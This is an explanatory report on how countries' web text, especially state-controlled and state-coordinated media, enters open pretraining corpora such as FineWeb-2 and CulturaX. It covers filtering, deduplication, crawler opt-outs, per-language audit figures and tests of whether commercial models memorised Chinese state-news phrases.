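# How national web corpora carry region-specific ideological content into pretrained language models

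## How does a country's web become a model's training text?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Most of its abilities, and much of the way it answers, come from its training text, the bulk of which is usually taken from the public web. The web differs between languages because different people write it, governments publish and delete different amounts of it, and in a small language one broadcaster or forum can account for a good part of everything online. Researchers want to know whether a country's web leaves political and moral leanings in a model, and whether those leanings show when people ask questions in that country's language.

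Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer has the network predict each next piece of text in a very large corpus, then adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Nobody labels sentences as true or fair during this stage, and a phrase that appears on ten thousand pages becomes more probable no matter who put it there. In post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it on sample conversations, ratings of its answers or rewards. Post-training uses far less text, but it can weaken or strengthen what the model learned in pretraining.

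### From a news page to a training document

If a newspaper in Reykjavík publishes an article about fishing quotas on its website, the article's route into a training corpus usually starts with Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that releases a free archive of web pages about once a month. The November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. Its crawler, CCBot, prioritizes addresses near the core of the web's link network, so it is more likely to collect pages from a well-connected site than from an isolated one. CCBot also checks each site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner can tell crawlers to stay away, so the article never enters the archive if the newspaper has barred CCBot. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the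 archive.

The archive stores each page as the server sent it, including code, menus and cookie notices, so corpus builders have to turn it into clean text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe in *FineWeb2* how they did this for more than a thousand languages. They first drop addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, then extract the text from each remaining page with a program called trafilatura.

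Next, a small classifier identifies the text's language from its character sequences and gives a confidence score. Penedo and colleagues used one that covers 1,880 languages, while an older tool used for many corpora covers 107. A page in a language that the tool doesn't cover either drops out or gets the wrong language label. The pipeline also drops pages that score below a cut-off. Penedo and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each language, at one standard deviation below the median score and always between 0.3 and 0.9. For Swahili, a cut-off near 0.3 worked best, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages that the classifier had marked as Swahili.

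This step sorts pages by language, not by country. If the Reykjavík paper also runs an English edition, those articles go into the same group as everything that Americans, Indians and Russian state broadcasters publish in English.

Then the builders remove duplicates. The usual method, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words (five in FineWeb-2), computes a compact fingerprint from them, and groups documents whose fingerprints nearly match. The builders keep one document from each group. If they compare documents across the whole collection, an agency report that twelve papers reprinted word for word is reduced to one copy. In English FineWeb they compare documents only within each crawl, so an article that stays online for years can appear many times. Repetition is common in news. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extracted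 118 million state media articles from the two FineWeb corpora, or 58 million if each text is counted once.

Quality and toxicity filters may run before or after this. *The Nordic Pile* (Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact rules used for Icelandic and its neighbours. At least 80% of the words in a document must contain a letter, and the average word length must be between two and ten characters. At least a tenth of the words must be stop words, which are common words such as "and" or "that" that running prose needs. The filters also discard documents that repeat too many lines or phrases. The toxicity filter uses a list of flagged words, each with a weight between 0 and 1. A document passes if it has fewer than four flagged words in total, fewer than three different ones, and a summed weight below one hundredth of its word count.

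The quota article easily passes all of these filters, but a court report that quotes the same slur four times fails, however long and sober it is. Öhman and colleagues did not apply every rule to every kind of source, but for simplicity they kept the thresholds the same across languages, which can work badly for languages less similar to English. Filtering and deduplication together removed about 20% of their data, and text from Common Crawl lost far more than any other category.

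The last decision is how often the model will meet what is left. Penedo and colleagues repeat some documents on purpose, using the number of copies they had found earlier together with signs of quality, and models trained on the result did better on their tests. A widely reprinted story can thus win back some of the weight it lost to deduplication. The developer also sets a share for each language. One common rule draws language *L* with probability

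$$p_L \propto n_L^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1,$$

where *n* is the amount of text in the language. In Common Crawl's archive for March 2026, English made up 41.06% of pages and Icelandic 0.038%, as Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, report. That is a ratio of about 1,080 to 1. With α at 0.3 it falls to about 8 to 1. The model then gets a fair amount of Icelandic, but it gets the same Icelandic pages over and over, and whatever slant they have comes with them.

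### The corpora that researchers can inspect

Commercial developers rarely disclose their training text, so nearly all the evidence comes from open corpora. Four recur in the research. Google's mC4 (2021) covers 101 languages. CulturaX (2024) merges mC4 with another collection and has 6.3 trillion tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text) in 167 languages. FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face first released in 2024, is English only; the version that Li and colleagues examined has over 15 trillion tokens from crawls between 2013 and mid-2025. Its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2 (2025), has 5 billion documents, or 20 terabytes, from crawls that end in 2024. An audit of non-English text in these corpora therefore covers text collected more than two years ago.

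### A national web and a language's web

Burkert and colleagues found that 4.99% of pages in the March 2026 crawl were in Chinese. Their list of languages does not include Russian. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts Russian at 6.5%, compared with 42.1% for English and 5.6% for Chinese. The shares change little between crawls. English was at 40.58% in July 2026, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), which also cautions that a count of pages is not a count of tokens.

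These shares follow the number of speakers only loosely. Arabic has a thousand times as many speakers as Icelandic (370 million against 370,000) but only seventeen times as many pages. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. Icelandic has roughly 750,000 pages in a crawl of 1.97 billion, few enough that a handful of busy sites can make up a noticeable part of them.

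A national web consists of the sites written in or for one country, so the Russian web is not the same as the web in Russian. For many languages, the national web is only part of what the model learns from in that language. Country domains give a rough idea of the gap. The table compares language shares, from Burkert and colleagues except for Russian, with the matching domains' shares of pages in Common Crawl's March 2025 crawl.

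| Language | Pages in the language (%) | Country domain | Pages under the domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6.5 | .ru | 4.36 |
| Chinese | 4.99 | .cn | 1.03 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | .es | 0.88 |
| Polish | 2.04 | .pl | 1.58 |
| Finnish | 0.37 | .fi | 0.34 |
| Icelandic | 0.038 | .is | 0.06 |

The crawls are about a year apart, so only the large differences are meaningful. Pages under .es amount to less than a fifth of Spanish-language pages, and the domains of Colombia, Argentina, Mexico, Chile and Peru together have more pages than Spain's. Iceland's domain, by contrast, has more pages than there are in Icelandic, presumably because many sites there publish in English. Domains are also an imprecise guide to where text comes from. Common Crawl notes that .com and .net, which account for 45% of pages in 2026, cannot be mapped to a region. Much of the Chinese text missing from .cn must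 be on those two domains, and people outside mainland China surely wrote some of it.

This difference determines whether a test can trace a political lean to one country's web. Nearly everyone who writes Icelandic lives under one government and one set of media laws, so if a model's answers in Icelandic lean some way, there is one national web to examine. A lean in Arabic could come from Qatari television, Egyptian newspapers or an exile's blog, which are all mixed together in the training text. Researchers who compare countries therefore often study only language-exclusive countries, which are home to at least 70% of their language's speakers.

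### Why the effect should be strongest in the language itself

A model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Penedo and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 250,000 entries in their experiments. A Chinese sentence and its English translation share almost no tokens except digits, punctuation and the occasional name in Latin letters. Icelandic and English share more, but mostly fragments of words. Pretraining makes some tokens more likely to follow others, so when Chinese documents repeatedly pair an institution's name with words of praise, they most directly affect the model's wording in Chinese.

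What a model learns in one language becomes partly available in others, because the network uses many of the same parameters for all languages. This is why a model can discuss in Icelandic matters that no Icelandic page has ever covered. The transfer is clearly incomplete, however. Across 29 languages, Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the quality of models' translations and the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl. If knowledge moved freely between languages, the share should matter much less, although developers also put more work into the big languages, so the text need not explain all of the correlation. Translation quality is only indirect evidence about political content, but there is direct evidence from an experiment with Chinese state news, in which the added documents changed a model's answers more in Chinese than in English.

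### How the content comes to differ between countries

Some text is plentiful because an institution pays for it. Li and colleagues point out that state media tends to be free to read, high in volume and available in many languages. A crawler that collects whatever is open will therefore collect a lot of it. State media's share of all pages ranges from a fraction of a percent in the largest languages to more than a sixth in Uyghur. Private sources can also produce text in bulk, as big discussion forums do every day.

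Censorship also shapes a corpus by keeping text off the web. When the law forbids newspapers to criticise the leadership, or a platform deletes posts that do, that criticism is already missing when crawlers collect the pages. Filters cannot restore it, and its absence is hard to measure because audits count the documents that are present. A corpus with little state media may therefore still be one-sided.

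Crawlers' access to sites is the newest of these differences. Li and colleagues found that the number of pages from editorially independent public broadcasters in the English crawls fell several-fold from late 2024, while the number from government-controlled outlets changed far less. They attribute the drop to publishers blocking crawlers. The broadcasters kept publishing as before, but the mix in the archive shifted towards government-controlled outlets. A 2025 paper that Common Crawl cites found that honouring such refusals barely reduces a model's general knowledge, but this does not establish how it affects the balance of opinion.

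### What would count as evidence

A disposition is a stable tendency to answer political or moral questions in one direction. Tracing one back to a corpus takes several kinds of evidence, since each has a gap that another has to fill. For a paper in *Nature*, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues studied Chinese state news in training data. They explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they ran a range of studies, none of which could prove the claim alone.

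A country's web text can carry ideological content into a model only if it is in the training data. For open corpora, an audit can check this by searching for web domains or distinctive phrases. An audit can't confirm what a commercial model trained on if its developer may have removed the material, but a model that can complete such phrases word for word has very probably trained on them.

Training on the text must also change the model's answers. The standard test is continued pretraining, in which researchers ask an open model a set of questions, train it further on the documents being studied, and ask the questions again. This design gives better evidence of causation than the others. But recently added documents have more influence than the same documents scattered through trillions of tokens, so the size of the change is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary pretraining, as Good Authority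 acknowledges. Penedo and colleagues used a cleaner design to test their pipeline. They trained pairs of models from scratch that were identical except for one step in the processing of their data. These models were small, with 1.46 billion parameters, and were scored on knowledge and reasoning. Running the same experiment on political answers with a model of commercial size would be very expensive.

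Finally, the models people use have to show the matching pattern. If state control of the media shapes training text, then answers about a government should be more favourable in its own language than in English, and the gap should widen as the press becomes less free. Researchers can test this prediction across dozens of countries without access to training data, but the result is only a correlation. Post-training that differs by language, a web search at the moment of answering, or a question that changed its tone in translation could each produce a similar gap.

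## How much of each language's web text comes from state media?

In the broadest count so far, an audit from October 2026, Li and colleagues searched both FineWeb corpora for pages from state media websites. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, covers 136 countries and 114 languages, and 79 million of its 118 million articles are in English. They took the articles from the corpora instead of crawling the outlets' sites, so they counted only text that had passed the corpora's filters and that developers can train on.

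The list of outlets comes from State Media Monitor, a database that the Media and Journalism Research Center updates every year. Its guide, *The State Media Matrix*, explains that researchers classify an outlet by who funds it, who owns it and appoints its board, and who decides what it covers. An outlet counts as predominantly state-funded if direct state support makes up at least half of its annual budget.

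Media outlets fall into seven types, depending on whether the state determines their coverage, funds them or manages them. The government determines the coverage of three types: state-controlled media, which it also funds and manages; captured public media, which it also owns or manages; and captured private media. Captured private media have private owners but depend on government contracts or advertising, according to State Media Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* (2025). The guide's example is Hungary, where the government reportedly controls nearly 500 outlets through a foundation without officially owning them. The other four types decide their own coverage and differ in whether the state funds them, manages them, both or neither.

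Li and colleagues merged the first three types into one label, controlled, and the other four into another, independent. This makes languages easy to compare but groups very different newsrooms together. The controlled label applies to 99.8% of state media pages in Hungarian, 97.9% in Tibetan and 84.6% in Catalan. State Media Monitor's *Global Findings 2025* (2025) put 512 of 606 outlets in the three government-run types that this label covers. The label depends entirely on editorial control, which State Media Monitor considers the hardest of its three factors to assess.

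The database names stations, newspapers and agencies but has no consistent list of their websites. Li and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, to generate a candidate address for each one, and checked every address by hand. They ended up with 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets and counted every page under those domains as state media.

### The shares by language

The table shows a selection of languages in FineWeb-2. The last column is the product of the two before it and gives the share of all pages in each language that come from controlled outlets.

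| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | State media (% of all pages) | Controlled (% of state media pages) | Controlled (% of all pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3 | 62.8 | 5.2 |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
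| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4 | 91.4 | 3.1 |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0 | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2 | 74.8 | 0.1 |

State media's share is highest in languages with little web text. The 17.8% in Uyghur is about 30,000 pages, while the 1.0% in Russian is about seven million. State outlets publish a lot in Russian and Chinese, but other sites publish so much more that the state share is small. Arabic and Turkish are notable exceptions, with relatively high shares for larger languages.

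Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, has almost the same share of state media text as Belarusian, and Māori has the same share as Khmer. But all the state media text in Nynorsk and Māori comes from editorially independent outlets. In all four languages, a few newsrooms' choices of topics and words strongly influence the corpus, and in Belarusian and Khmer, governments made many of those choices.

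Some languages have few sources of web text other than state media. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026) describes a corpus in Cham, Khmer and Tay-Nung, three minority languages in Vietnam. Two websites run by the state radio broadcaster, Voice of Vietnam, supplied over 81% of the text, and a newspaper in Can Tho supplied most of the rest. The corpus builders chose their sources, so the 81% does not measure state media's share of the open web, but they probably would not have relied so much on one broadcaster if other text had been easy to find.

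### Whose outlets supply the text?

State media text in a language may come from outside the country where people speak it. Li and colleagues give totals by language and by country, but not for each combination of the two. For several languages, comparing these totals is still enough to tell where the text comes from.

Hausa has about 40,000 state media pages, 97.4% of them from independent outlets. Nigeria's state outlets are all controlled rather than independent and have just 323 non-English pages, so foreign public broadcasters must supply nearly all of the Hausa text. Swahili is similar, with some 57,000 state media pages, mostly from independent outlets, while Kenyan and Tanzanian outlets together have about 2,500 non-English pages.

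Belarusian state outlets have 852,000 non-English pages, but at most 98,000 can be in Belarusian. The rest are presumably in Russian, so most of what the Belarusian government publishes ends up in the Russian part of the corpus, where it is a tiny fraction of the text.

The Serbian figures suggest a problem with the language labels. Serbia's outlets have 991,000 pages in FineWeb-2, but only about 250,000 state media pages are labeled Serbian, counting both scripts. About a million state media pages are labeled Bosnian, although Bosnia's own outlets have only 93,000. The most likely explanation is that the language classifier mistakes most Latin-script Serbian for Bosnian, which is nearly identical in writing. If so, the 7.0% in the table covers only the small share of Serbian text that was labeled correctly.

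Uyghur needs the most care because the United States also funds news in it. The audit lists Radio Free Asia, which broadcasts in Uyghur, under its funder, the U.S. Agency for Global Media. State Media Monitor classed this agency as independent until 2024 and as state-controlled from 2025. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 label to everything under the agency, so a Radio Free Asia article critical of Beijing can count as state-controlled, just as an article from a party newspaper in Xinjiang does. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), last updated in October 2026, bases the label on reported interference in editorial decisions at Voice of America. The organization applies the label only to the federal broadcasters and says that grantees such as Radio Free Asia need their own assessment.

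The published totals only partly show who produced this text. Controlled outlets supply about 17,000 of the 30,000 Uyghur pages, independent outlets supply none, and the remaining 12,000 or so come from outlets without a label. All pages from Chinese and American outlets are labelled, so the unlabelled ones must come from other countries. Turkish and Kazakh outlets are the obvious candidates, with roughly 220,000 and 170,000 unlabelled pages across all languages. It is unknown how many of the 17,000 pages come from Chinese, American or other controlled outlets. Chinese state outlets supply at most 10.4% of all Uyghur pages, and possibly much less, so the 17.8% figure does not measure Chinese propaganda.

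The same uncertainty affects Turkmen. Turkmenistan's outlets have fewer than 10,000 pages outside English, which is at most half of the state media text in Turkmen. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, another American grantee that the audit counts as controlled, publishes in 27 languages across the former Soviet Union and nearby countries, so it may account for some of the rest.

State media's 0.2% share of Chinese web text is over a million pages, but surprisingly few come from the mainland. Mainland outlets have only 419,000 pages in all languages other than English. Outlets in Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan have almost 800,000 between them. China's state press is enormous, so either crawlers reach few of its sites or the list of state media addresses misses many of them.

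### Why the controlled share rose in English

English FineWeb is organised by crawl, so Li and colleagues could track how the mix changed over time. They found that controlled outlets rose from 39% of English state media pages in 2013 to 93% in mid-2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

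| Crawl | State media (% of all pages) | Controlled (% of state media pages) | Controlled (% of all pages) | Independent (% of all pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 | 0.36 | 39 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Early 2017 | 0.6 | 64 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19 | 93 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Controlled outlets supplied 14 of every 10,000 English pages in 2013, about 39 at their peak in early 2017, and 18 in 2025. The number from independent outlets fell from 22 to one. A corpus made from the newest crawls therefore has a share of controlled state media less than half that of a corpus from early 2017, and it contains almost nothing from public broadcasters.

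The shift came in two jumps with different causes. In the second half of 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. The second jump came from a fall in independent pages. Li and colleagues date it to late 2024, but their figures for each crawl show it starting earlier. The controlled share was around 70% in autumn 2023, above 80% by early 2024, 85% at the start of 2025 and 93% that June.

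Some of this increase could come from the labels, since the audit applies the 2025 labels to every year. The American agency's outlets alone have about 9 million English pages, all of which would have counted as independent under the 2024 labels. Li and colleagues repeated the count with the 2022 typology and found a rise from 33% to 82%. The level is lower but the increase is about as large, so the reclassification did not create the trend. The fixed labels can still mislead for individual countries. Poland's outlets count as 95% independent in FineWeb-2 for all years, although the Law and Justice party controlled public television until December 2023.

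### Which publishers block the crawlers?

The audit's only evidence that publishers' blocking caused the second jump is page counts, but the history of robots.txt files fits this explanation. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that publishers began blocking AI crawlers in stages from mid-2023, and that about 75% of its sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

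Many news sites block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* that only nine of the 50 biggest British and American news sites allowed it. The BBC, one of the largest independent broadcasters, blocked all eleven crawlers on Tobitt's list. In IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running count of about 500 publishers by the news industry's standards body, CCBot is the most blocked AI crawler, at 41.3%. A stricter test of the explanation would compare the date each broadcaster blocked CCBot with its page count in later crawls.

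The share of news sites that block AI crawlers varies greatly between countries. Fletcher (2024), in *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers*, examined the most used news sites in ten countries at the end of 2023. In the United States, 79% blocked OpenAI, compared with 20% in Mexico and Poland. Newspapers' sites blocked more often than broadcasters' sites. In a newer count by Thunderbit, a company that sells web-scraping software, 88% of German news sites, 80% of French ones and none of the Russian ones blocked at least one AI crawler. That count covers only sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, so the figure for a single country may be based on only a few sites.

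There is less evidence for individual languages. The Swiss developers of the open model *Apertus* removed all text from sites that now block AI crawlers, including text from older crawls. According to *Apertus* (2025), English lost more than the other languages. FineWeb-2 lost roughly 4% of its tokens, mainly in the large European languages. This is close to the 5–7% that *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found for three major web corpora in April 2024.

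These losses are modest for a whole corpus, but a small language could lose much more. If all the independent outlets that publish in Nynorsk refused crawlers, new crawls would no longer update up to 7.7% of its pages. The audit's language shares come from crawls that end in mid-2024, so they miss much of the recent blocking. Li and colleagues give no trend for any language except English.

Opt-outs also change the mix of private news outlets in web corpora. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. OpenAI's training crawler was blocked by 55.4% of the outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% of those rated low. They also classified about 15,000 domains by the party registration of the Americans who shared their links. Among domains with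 a politically balanced audience, 18.5% blocked the crawler, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan domains on either side. In September 2022, before the wave of opt-outs, balanced and partisan sites had blocked CCBot at similar rates, 2.6% and 3.0% respectively.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that strongly partisan domains' share of FineWeb tokens rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, though they do not claim that blocking caused the rise. They report much larger increases when comparing different years, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Their findings cover only English text and American politics, and nobody seems to have done the same analysis for other languages.

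A robots.txt file is only a request, but some sites also block crawlers at the server. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) tested for this by visiting sites under the name of Anthropic's crawler, and found active blocking at 24.8% of reputable news sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites. The difference between the two groups in what crawlers collect may therefore be smaller than the robots.txt files suggest.

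The gap could also spread to older text. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a trade group representing 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC, asked Common Crawl to remove pages from dozens of their websites. American state-funded broadcasting is also shrinking. According to State Media Monitor, Voice of America was broadcasting in eight languages in October 2026, none of them English, down from 49 before March 2025.

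### What a count of domains misses

A page's domain identifies its publisher but doesn't show what the page is about. The few sample articles that Li and colleagues print include an Azerbaijani agency's item on how bees make honey, a report from Qatar on the FA Cup draw and a South African piece about the singer Davido's new album. Much of what controlled outlets publish is presumably like this, so the share of pages with a political message must be smaller than the shares in the tables. But the audit divides by all web pages, including shops and recipes, so state media's share of the news in a corpus, which matters more for political questions, would be considerably higher.

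The audit also examined content for one conflict. Li and colleagues used language models to extract factual statements from 269,001 articles by state-controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine, then grouped the statements by topic. The English articles included 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine, and Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the English statements in most of the topics about Crimea. Russian outlets typically describe Crimea as rejoining Russia in March 2014, while Ukrainian outlets describe Russia as annexing it. The article counts were much closer in the two countries' own languages, at 31,000 for Russia and 17,951 for Ukraine. Private newspapers also cover Crimea in English, so the whole corpus is surely less lopsided than the state-media articles alone.

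The audit's list of addresses is also incomplete. It has 1,910 addresses, while State Media Monitor counted nearly 7,000 stations, titles and agencies in its 2024 edition, according to a release reproduced in the Press Council of South Africa's *Government-controlled media dominates around the world, says new report* (2024). Outlets that have moved to a new domain may be missing from the early crawls. Countries whose state media is mainly radio and television, such as India, hardly appear.

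A list of media outlets omits government websites, even where they publish most of the text. *CMHG* (2025), a dataset for training models to write headlines in China's minority languages, collected 50,000 Uyghur documents from Chinese websites. Government documents made up 85% of them, and news from sites such as Tianshan Net made up the rest. Government documents were also 66% of the Tibetan text and all of the Mongolian text, because so few Mongolian news articles were found. The dataset covers only selected sites, so these percentages are not shares of the web. Still, if FineWeb-2 contains many such government pages, the state's share of its Uyghur text is higher than 17.8%.

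The method also misses state-written text on non-state sites. If a commercial portal reprints a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency, the audit counts the page as private. Such reprinting is common in Chinese, so the 0.2% figure is a minimum.

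## How does Chinese state-written news enter training data, and what does it do to a model?

Researchers can find state-written text on non-state sites by searching for its wording instead of its web domain. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this for the Chinese part of CulturaX in *State media control influences large language models*, which *Nature* published in May 2026. Three of the paper's six studies trace Chinese state news from the web into a model, and the other three compare commercial models' answers in different languages.

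China suits this kind of search because its government sometimes writes the news itself. The Communist Party's Publicity Department, or another central body, sends newspapers a script, and both party and commercial papers print it. In earlier work, several of the same researchers identified 530,694 scripted articles in a collection of about ten million newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022. These identifications are predictions, so some are presumably wrong.

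Waight and colleagues also added 198,872 news articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. The technology company Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Publicity Department. The researchers use the term "state-coordinated media" for both the scripted articles and the app's articles. After cleaning the text and removing duplicates, they had 423,134 scripted articles and 198,693 app articles.

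### Searching for the wording

The Chinese part of CulturaX has 189.5 million documents. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the researchers first used a program to split each document into words. They then listed every run of five consecutive words and compared the lists by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

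Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times run *i* occurs in document *a*. Two documents score 0 if they share no run of five words, and 1 if they are identical. Waight and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match.

A cut-off of 0.2 requires a good deal of copying. Two 304-word documents, each with 300 different five-word runs, must share 60 runs to reach it, which takes a copied passage of 64 words. The cut-off is also low enough to allow for the advertisements and other articles that a crawled page often includes. A page that reprints the whole 304-word article still just counts as a match if it is 25 times as long as the article.

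The team chose the cut-off after two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text copied from the other or both copied from a common source. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, and the rates were higher for pairs with higher scores. A minority of the weakest matches are therefore probably coincidences caused by set phrases.

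The matches came to 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Most of them share only some sections with a state article rather than reprinting it in full. When the assistants judged whether the document and the state article had the same main subject, they most often answered that there was no main subject, usually because the CulturaX document combined several items from one web page. The 1.64% is therefore the share of documents that contain a stretch of official wording, which could be quite different from the share of all Chinese text that the state wrote.

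Partial copying also explains how so much of this text survived deduplication. CulturaX's pipeline had already removed near-identical documents, but pages that share only one passage are not near-identical, however many of them contain it.

The matches are concentrated in political text. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The highest rate is for plenary sessions of the party's Central Committee, but the choice of keywords probably raised it. A document had to contain the Chinese terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session", and people who write out all three are often following an official text. This is less of a problem for leaders' names, because critics use them too.

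The 1.64% also depends on what the researchers searched for. As a check, they used 7.2 million web articles from Xinhua and almost ten years of transcripts from *Xinwen Lianbo*, the evening news on state television. More documents matched this larger collection, including documents about football and the weather, which state outlets also cover. The rate differs between the five collections that make up CulturaX as well. Google's mC4 has the highest, at 2.1%, according to the team's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*

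In Good Authority, the researchers write that state-produced news is 41 times more common in such a corpus than Chinese-language Wikipedia. This comparison is uneven because it counts every document that shares wording with state news but only those Wikipedia documents that come from Wikipedia's own domain, although other sites copy Wikipedia too. In a fairer comparison in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Waight and colleagues used the same method to search for the wording of 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles and found it in 0.13% of documents. By that measure, state-coordinated wording is about twelve times as common as Wikipedia's.

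### Most matches lie outside official websites

The team then checked where the matched documents came from by searching their web addresses for government domains and 3,383 mainland news websites listed by a commercial news database. Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from one of these sites, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX. They consider both figures approximate, because their list surely misses some sites and an address can contain another site's name.

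The rest are spread across many websites. The ten sites with the most matches together have about 21,000 of the 3.1 million. The top site belongs to the party's Beijing committee and has 4,059 matches, followed by Xinhua's site with 3,333. The top ten also includes a biotech company, a site for reading fiction and a machine manufacturer, which has 1,571 matches, the same number as the online edition of the *People's Daily*.

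Waight and colleagues suggest that state wording enters the corpus in two ways. Common Crawl collects pages from newspapers that have to carry state scripts. More often, they think, the wording enters because official phrases have become the standard way to write about politics in China and spread from site to site without further instruction. The phrases then reach readers and crawlers through apps, reposts and everyday web pages, with no sign of who wrote them. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* calls this recirculation.

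The figures fit this account. If the overall match rate also holds for documents with usable addresses, about 2.6% of documents on known government and news sites match state-coordinated wording, only slightly more than the 1.6% of documents elsewhere.

Li and colleagues found 0.2% of Chinese pages on state media domains. In CulturaX, 1.64% of Chinese documents match the state's wording, and 12.2% of those are on known government and news sites, which is also 0.2% of all Chinese documents. This suggests that counting domains finds only about an eighth of the pages that carry the state's wording. The table compares these measures.

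| What the researchers counted | Corpus | Share of Chinese documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on state media domains | FineWeb-2 | 0.2 |
| Documents that share wording with state-coordinated media | CulturaX | 1.64 |
| The part of these on known government or news sites | CulturaX | 0.20 |
| All documents on gov.cn or the courts' website | CulturaX | 1.65 |
| All documents on known government or news sites | CulturaX | 7.64 |
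| Documents that share wording with Chinese Wikipedia | CulturaX | 0.13 |
| Documents on Chinese Wikipedia's domain | CulturaX | 0.04 |

Both figures are 0.2%, which is suggestive but could be a coincidence. Li and colleagues counted every page on state outlets' sites, whatever their topic, while the CulturaX figure includes only pages with matching text. The lists of sites also differ. Li and colleagues included state outlets in Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan but no government websites, whereas the CulturaX list covers mainland government sites and many commercial news portals. The corpora also come from different crawls and went through different filters.

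The table also shows that a domain count depends heavily on the list of sites, since the same method gives 7.64% with the longer list instead of 0.2%. A proper test would apply both methods to one corpus with one list of sites, and apparently nobody has done this yet. The CulturaX data does show that most of the matching documents come from sites that the team could not identify as government or news.

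### Have commercial models trained on this text?

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had trained on state news by prompting them to complete phrases from it. A model can reproduce only a little of its training text, mostly passages that appeared many times, so the team looked for phrases that are both common and distinctive. They used lasso regression, which selects the few features that best predict an outcome, to find the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media. They chose 1,000 control phrases the same way from CulturaX documents that share hardly any wording with state news.

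Each model received the first ten words of a phrase and continued it. The score was the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the continuation into the real ending, divided by the length of the longer text. A phrase counted as memorised if its score was below 0.4. The test covered three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and two Anthropic models (Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet), and excluded refusals.

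The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and did at least as well on them as on the control phrases. This shows only that the models had probably seen the state phrases. Because these were the phrases most likely to be memorised, the completion rates do not measure how much of the training text came from the state.

A model might also complete a phrase it had never seen if the language allows only one natural ending. The researchers tested this explanation by calculating the entropy of each ten-word opening in a 5% sample of the Chinese part of CulturaX:

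$$H(X)=-\sum_{i} p(x_i)\log p(x_i)$$

In this formula, *p(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the share of cases in which the opening *X* continues with the ending *x<sub>i</sub>*. The entropy is zero if the opening always has the same ending, and it rises as the endings become more varied. Only 6.47% of the state openings had an entropy of zero, compared with 44% of the control openings, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

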